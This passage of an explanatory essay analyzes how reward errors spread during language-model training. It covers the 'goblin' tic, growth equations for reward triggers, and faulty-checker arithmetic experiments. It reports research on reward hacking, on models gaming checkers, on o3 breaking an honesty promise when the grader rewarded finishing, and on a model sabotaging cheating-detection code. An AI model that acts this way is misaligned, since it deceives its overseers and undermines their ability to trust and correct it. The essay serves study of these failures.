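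The prompt explained some of this, but the increase from one model to the next suggested that training also contributed. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets. Like bold text in the earlier experiments, the words had become a trigger, a feature that earns reward whether or not the answer is good.

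OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the use of creature words also grew without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. The words could still be much rarer without it. For example, if the share of answers containing them rose from 1% to 3% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it, both shares would have tripled.

The habit lasted partly because developers often train new models to imitate earlier models' answers. If a reward makes the word "goblin" more common, more of those answers will contain it, and the next model can learn the word without being trained with that reward. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

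OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even when Nerdy responses were left out. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to limit these mentions.

### Finding, removing and checking the errors

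Users noticed the sycophancy within two days because it changed the tone of whole conversations. The overuse of "goblin" took months to attract serious attention because a single mention in an answer is harmless. Once someone looked, it was much easier to trace than the sycophancy, because a program can count a word and compare the rewards of answers with and without it. Sycophancy is harder to measure because a grader has to recognize when the user is wrong.

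A developer could run the search for words before training instead of afterwards. *CharacterFlywheel* compares how often phrases, emoji and other features appear in preferred and rejected answers, and tracks the same features after each stage of training. Such a check would catch "goblin" only if it covered every word, because nobody would have thought to put "goblin" on a list of words to check.

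The sycophantic update reached ChatGPT's users all at once, but OpenAI could undo it in about a day by restoring the earlier model. This removed the sycophancy the update had added, but not what was already there. The creature words spread more slowly and were harder to remove, because they had entered the data for a later model and restoring an earlier version would not have cleaned that data.

Outsiders can't check most of either explanation. For GPT-4o, OpenAI hasn't disclosed the weight of the thumbs reward, the detailed A/B results or the effect of each change on its own. For the creature words, it hasn't said whether people, a judge or a rule produced the Nerdy reward, how much mentioning a goblin raised it, or how many datasets there were. The reported 76.2% could be 16 of 21 datasets, and 21 coin tosses would give a result at least that high about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets,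 the same percentage would be stronger evidence.

The instruction in Codex was easier to examine because it sits in a file on users' computers. On April 28, the day before OpenAI published its explanation, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, guessed in a post that the model "would otherwise mention goblins a lot". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quoted the post. OpenAI then published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users could test the guess.

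## When a reward error becomes something the model pursues

The word "goblin" spread through ChatGPT's answers because answers containing it tended to earn more reward. Many other reward errors never spread. Whether an error spreads depends on how often the policy already produces answers that trigger it and how much more reward those answers earn than the policy's other answers.

### When a trigger spreads

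Let p be the share of a policy's answers that contain a trigger. Suppose training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how far its average reward lies above or below the average for all answers. If answers with the trigger earn r₁ on average and the others earn r₀, the overall average is pr₁ + (1−p)r₀. The trigger's lead over that average is (1−p)(r₁−r₀), so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = r_1 - r_0$$

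The trigger spreads if Δ is positive and fades if Δ is negative. Suppose a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and 60% of ordinary answers get a 1. A trigger that always gets a 1 has Δ = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so it spreads. A trigger that gets a 1 half the time has Δ = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it fades, even if every 1 it gets is a mistake.

If Δ stays the same, the time a trigger takes to reach half of all answers from a starting share p₀ is

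$$t = \frac{1}{\Delta}\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

With Δ = 0.4, this is about 17 units from a start of 0.1% and 5.5 units from a start of 10%. The learning rate determines how long a unit is. A trigger that never appears can't spread, because training only reinforces answers that the policy writes.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar equation for group relative policy optimization, which compares several attempts at the same prompt. It squares p(1−p), which slows the growth of rare behavior much more. For this trigger, the equation implies that starting at 0.1% takes roughly 80 times as long as starting at 10%, instead of three times as long.

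A trait can also spread without affecting the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to its covariance with reward. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, that covariance equals p(1−p)Δ, where p is the share of answers with the trait and Δ is the average reward of answers with it minus that of answers without it. In a simulation that kept the reward function fixed, a trait spread when it was more common among good answers and faded when it was more common among bad ones.

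### What changes as ordinary answers improve

Δ changes during training because the policy gets better at the task. Suppose a trigger makes the answer wrong, so the answer earns a reward only when the checker makes a mistake.

| Ordinary answers that are correct | Δ if the trigger always pays | Δ if it pays 80% of the time | Δ if it pays 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
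| 60% | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 90% | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

A trigger that is rewarded half the time has an advantage over ordinary answers while the policy is weak, but loses it once more than half of those answers are correct. The outcome depends on whether the trigger comes to dominate the policy's answers before then. A trigger that is always rewarded spreads more slowly as the policy improves, but its average reward never falls below that of ordinary answers.

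A trigger that doesn't change how often answers are correct also can't lower the average reward, however rarely it fools the checker. It adds rewards for some wrong answers without losing any for right ones. If 60% of answers are correct with or without the trigger, and the checker approves half of the wrong answers that contain it, answers with the trigger average a reward of 0.8, compared with 0.6 without it, so Δ is +0.2.

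### Arithmetic with a faulty checker

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested triggers on sums of three to six decimal numbers, where a program can compute the right answer. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B were each trained for 500 steps with checkers that contained a deliberate error. Both models started at about 20% accuracy. The table shows their accuracy on new problems after training, measured by an error-free checker.

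| Error in the training checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Approves wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

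When the models used the word "python", they wrote Python code instead of calculating step by step. The code was never run, and the models made up its output. Using "certainly" changed only the opening of an answer, and the arithmetic that followed was mostly right. Accuracy still stalled, because once nearly every attempt earned the full reward, the models had no differences between attempts to learn from. Part of Qwen's rise to 64.3% may not reflect better arithmetic, since the untrained model scored 53.3% when its answers were sampled less randomly.

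Egashira and colleagues also tested less reliable triggers. When "python" earned a false approval only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a correct checker. When it worked 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy at first headed toward collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. Both results fit the changing value of Δ. Even the 50% trigger had an advantage at the start, but ordinary accuracy probably passed 50% before the models learned to exploit it. The models had more time to learn the 80% trigger because it kept its advantage until ordinary accuracy passed 80%.

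Gupta and Joshi give a different reason why the trigger that was rewarded half the time was harmless, which is that its "conditional advantage" was low. But Egashira and colleagues define conditional advantage as how much better or worse than average the answers with the trigger are according to the correct checker, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty checker rewards the trigger.

Conditional advantage helps explain which triggers cause collapse and which cause a plateau. Egashira and colleagues rewarded OLMo for various three-word phrases, with one training run per phrase. Frequent phrases led to a plateau if they were more common in correct answers and to collapse if they were more common in wrong ones.

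How often a phrase appeared before training also mattered. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers and "let me verify" in 5.9%, and both were somewhat more common in wrong answers. Rewarding "reason step by" made the model repeat its instructions instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%. Rewarding "let me verify" did little harm. The model stopped using the phrase and reached 89% accuracy.

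The simple growth equation wrongly predicts that "let me verify" will spread, because it implies that a phrase that is always rewarded spreads from any starting share. The equation treats using the phrase as a choice separate from the rest of the answer. In a real network, reinforcing correct answers that lack the phrase can also make it rarer, which may be enough to eliminate it if it starts out uncommon. The equation does correctly predict that a phrase that never appears will not spread. An instruction-trained Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word had no effect.

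The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer caused performance to plateau. Accepting near misses on only one side let through fewer wrong answers at first but gave worse results, especially for OLMo, perhaps because training then pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

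Wrong rejections did less harm because a policy can learn to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

Using a correct checker on some steps also helped. One step in ten was enough to prevent most of the damage from triggers that caused a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required the checker on every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

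### Checker errors that nobody planted

Naturally occurring errors may offer the policy less to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied mistakes in a set of code tests already in use. Gupta and Joshi report that leaky tests of this kind inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. A weak test may accept a particular wrong program, but that program doesn't help on the next problem, so the policy has no general trick to learn.

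Language-model judges are more vulnerable because the same phrase can lead them to misjudge answers to many problems. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge tended to approve answers that opened with stock phrases. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:".

### Random errors and the J factor

A random checker error has no trigger to learn, so what matters is how much more often correct answers earn a reward than wrong ones. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker approves, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer earns a reward with probability 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer with probability equal to the false-positive rate. The difference is

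$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

If p is now the share of correct answers, J replaces Δ in the growth equation. Correct answers spread if J is positive and die out if it is negative. A checker that approves 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones has J = 0.5, so by this equation learning takes twice as long as with a perfect checker. If both error rates equal ε, J is 1−2ε, the same factor by which random flips shrink a preference.

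In Rad and colleagues' theory, random noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Speed still affects the result when training has to stop. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 without noise. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were approvals. The gap between those two scores at the same J suggests that J doesn't capture everything about random errors. In another study they review, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though J was 0.4.

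J is less reliable when a policy can exploit the errors. The checker that rewarded "python" never rejected a correct answer, so its J couldn't fall below zero. The sign of J therefore implied that accuracy wouldn't collapse, but it did. The rule fails because it treats all wrong answers as equally likely to win approval. It also assumes that a policy can simply give correct answers more often, but the correct answer is different for every problem. A policy learns methods that carry over from one problem to the next, and the method that always won approval produced wrong answers.

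### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much noise is tolerable. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 Python problems and tested it on 90 others. Each time a problem came up in training, there was a fixed probability that they reversed the test results for all attempts at it. The average test reward was 0.890 without noise. It fell by less than 1 point at noise rates up to 20% and by 2.0 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are imprecise enough that the 95% interval at 20% noise includes a loss of 2.9 points.

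Zhu and Kang found noise more harmful in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which Gupta and Joshi summarize. Zhu and Kang replaced answers in the key with the model's own wrong answers. Results got steadily worse as the share of wrong answers increased, and accuracy on a mathematics test was 9.0 points lower when the whole key was wrong. They also found that 16.4% of the labels built from a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct. Such mistakes can make training look more tolerant of noise than it is.

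The results conflict less than the titles do. "Good enough" refers to noise of up to about 30%, while the 9-point loss comes from an answer key with no right answers. Plesner and colleagues also redrew their flips on every pass, so a problem with reversed rewards on one pass would usually have correct ones on the next, whereas a wrong entry in an answer key rewards the same mistake every time. In this case, the model already tended to make that mistake.

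Even random errors can do more harm when they affect individual attempts rather than whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues' best score with Qwen was 0.891 when they reversed the rewards for whole groups of attempts and 0.864 when they reversed them for individual attempts, compared with 0.900 without noise. Each figure is based on only two to six runs, but the difference has a plausible explanation. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct, reversing all their rewards leaves them equal, so the problem has no effect on training. Reversing only one makes a correct answer look much worse than the other seven. If each reward has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, at least one is reversed in 57% of such groups.

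Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model as the checker and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller checker may have made more errors, more consistent errors or both, but a single run with each isn't enough to tell which.

### What may not apply to preference labels

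Researchers could measure the damage in these experiments because they had a correct checker. Preference training usually lacks one, so a developer may not notice when a trigger starts to spread.

Another difference is that a checker's reward can't exceed 1, so a trigger adds nothing to an answer that is already correct, and its advantage shrinks as the policy improves. A reward model's score has no such limit. If bold text adds 0.5 to every score, Δ stays at 0.5 however good the policy becomes. The policy may also score higher by using more bold text, so training needn't level off once every answer contains some. Over-optimization can therefore continue past the point where the arithmetic models stopped changing.

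A KL penalty limits this growth. With a fixed bonus of Δ = 0.4 and β = 0.1, a trigger that starts in 10% of answers ends up in 86% of the best policy's answers, and one that starts in 0.1% ends up in 5%. Without the penalty, both eventually reach 100% under the growth equation.

The growth equation doesn't describe DPO on a fixed set of pairs, because training doesn't reward the policy for new answers. A feature can still become more common in the policy's answers, as bold headings did.

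### Habits and reward-seeking

A model that opens every answer with "Certainly" has picked up a habit, and the growth equation doesn't require it to know that a grader exists. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and can do so in situations where it was never trained. The two can be impossible to tell apart while the grader's standards stay the same. If the standards changed, the habit would last until further training removed it, but a reward-seeking model would change its behavior as soon as it learned about the new standards.

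A reward-seeking model can also misbehave when the grader is accurate, if the model is wrong about what the grader rewards. OpenAI gives the example of a test in which a model should refuse dangerous instructions. The model may correctly recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that following every instruction will earn the reward.

One hypothesis, from the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, is that training on more diverse tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards can raise reward on every kind of task, whereas a trick such as writing "python" works on only one.

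Suppose training covers 20 kinds of task for three units of time each, 60 in total. A trick with Δ = 0.4 works on one kind of task and starts in 1% of answers there. Under the growth equation, it reaches only 3% after its three units. Reward-seeking has a smaller advantage of 0.2 and starts at 0.01%, but if it carries over fully from task to task, it grows for all 60 units and reaches 94%. If all 60 units went to a single kind of task, the trick would reach half of the answers after 12 units, while reward-seeking on its own would take 46.

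Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, makes such arguments more general. It introduces "trait selection decomposition", a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it in several training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across tasks, including reward-seeking. Testing this prediction requires a way to detect reward-seeking in a model.

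### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They train two copies of a model on thousands of fictional documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. They then give both copies ordinary coding tasks. If each copy writes code the way the grader in its own documents prefers, the model is acting on beliefs about the grader.

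The documents describe the preferences of people and graders but never how a model behaves, so the copies can't imitate an example. The grader and the users have opposite preferences because a helpful model that learns only what the grader prefers might otherwise assume that users prefer it too.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for each model on short Python tasks. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly, averaged over 14 coding tests.

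They also tested whether the model would break an explicit promise to be honest in order to finish a coding task. In some of these documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while in others the two were reversed.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
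|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version might simply have been better at using everything it read. The coding tests are evidence against this, because preferences attributed to users, leadership or a fictional EU law didn't gain influence in the same way when the grader wasn't involved. The documents about graders might also have been more persuasive than the others. Højmark and colleagues matched the documents for length, tone and variety but can't rule this out. But a constant difference in persuasiveness wouldn't by itself explain why the effect grew during training.

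In the early version, both sets of documents also had the side effect of making broken promises much rarer than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The 16-point difference is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

It is unclear how far the result generalizes, because it comes from one training run and the trend was stronger in some coding tests than in others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small course project by a LessWrong user, applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

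### Wider effects of learned cheating

Learning to exploit a checker may make a model more reward-seeking in general. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Reversing the grader's supposed preferences shifted the original model's behavior by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks whose checkers it could fool. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Preference training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved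 when working as an agent.

This bad behavior may have spread because the model learned to act like the kind of character that cheats, not necessarily because it was seeking reward. Sabotaging a safety project doesn't obviously please a grader. Consistent with this, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable (inoculation prompting) largely prevented the wider misbehavior, even though the model still cheated. Less reassuringly, Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that the prompt may reinforce reward-seeking and merely tie it to situations that resemble training.

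No study seems to have traced the whole process from biased preference labels to reward-seeking. Zhang and colleagues traced a bias from labels about bold text through a reward model to a policy, but they didn't test what the policy believed about its grader. Instead of biased labels, MacDiarmid and colleagues started with exploitable coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues started with a model trained mainly for capabilities. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), which Højmark and colleagues describe. A model learned from fictional documents what reward models prefer, and then behaved accordingly. Because the model learned this from documents, the experiment doesn't show that a model would work out a reward model's biases from being trained on that reward model's scores.

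Researchers could test the missing step by training one policy with the reward model that favors bold text and another with an unbiased one. They would then teach one copy of each policy that the grader now rewards plain text while users prefer bold, and teach another copy the reverse. If the first policy used bold text in both cases, it would have learned a habit. If it used whichever style the grader rewarded, and did so more than the second policy, the biased labels would have made it more reward-seeking.
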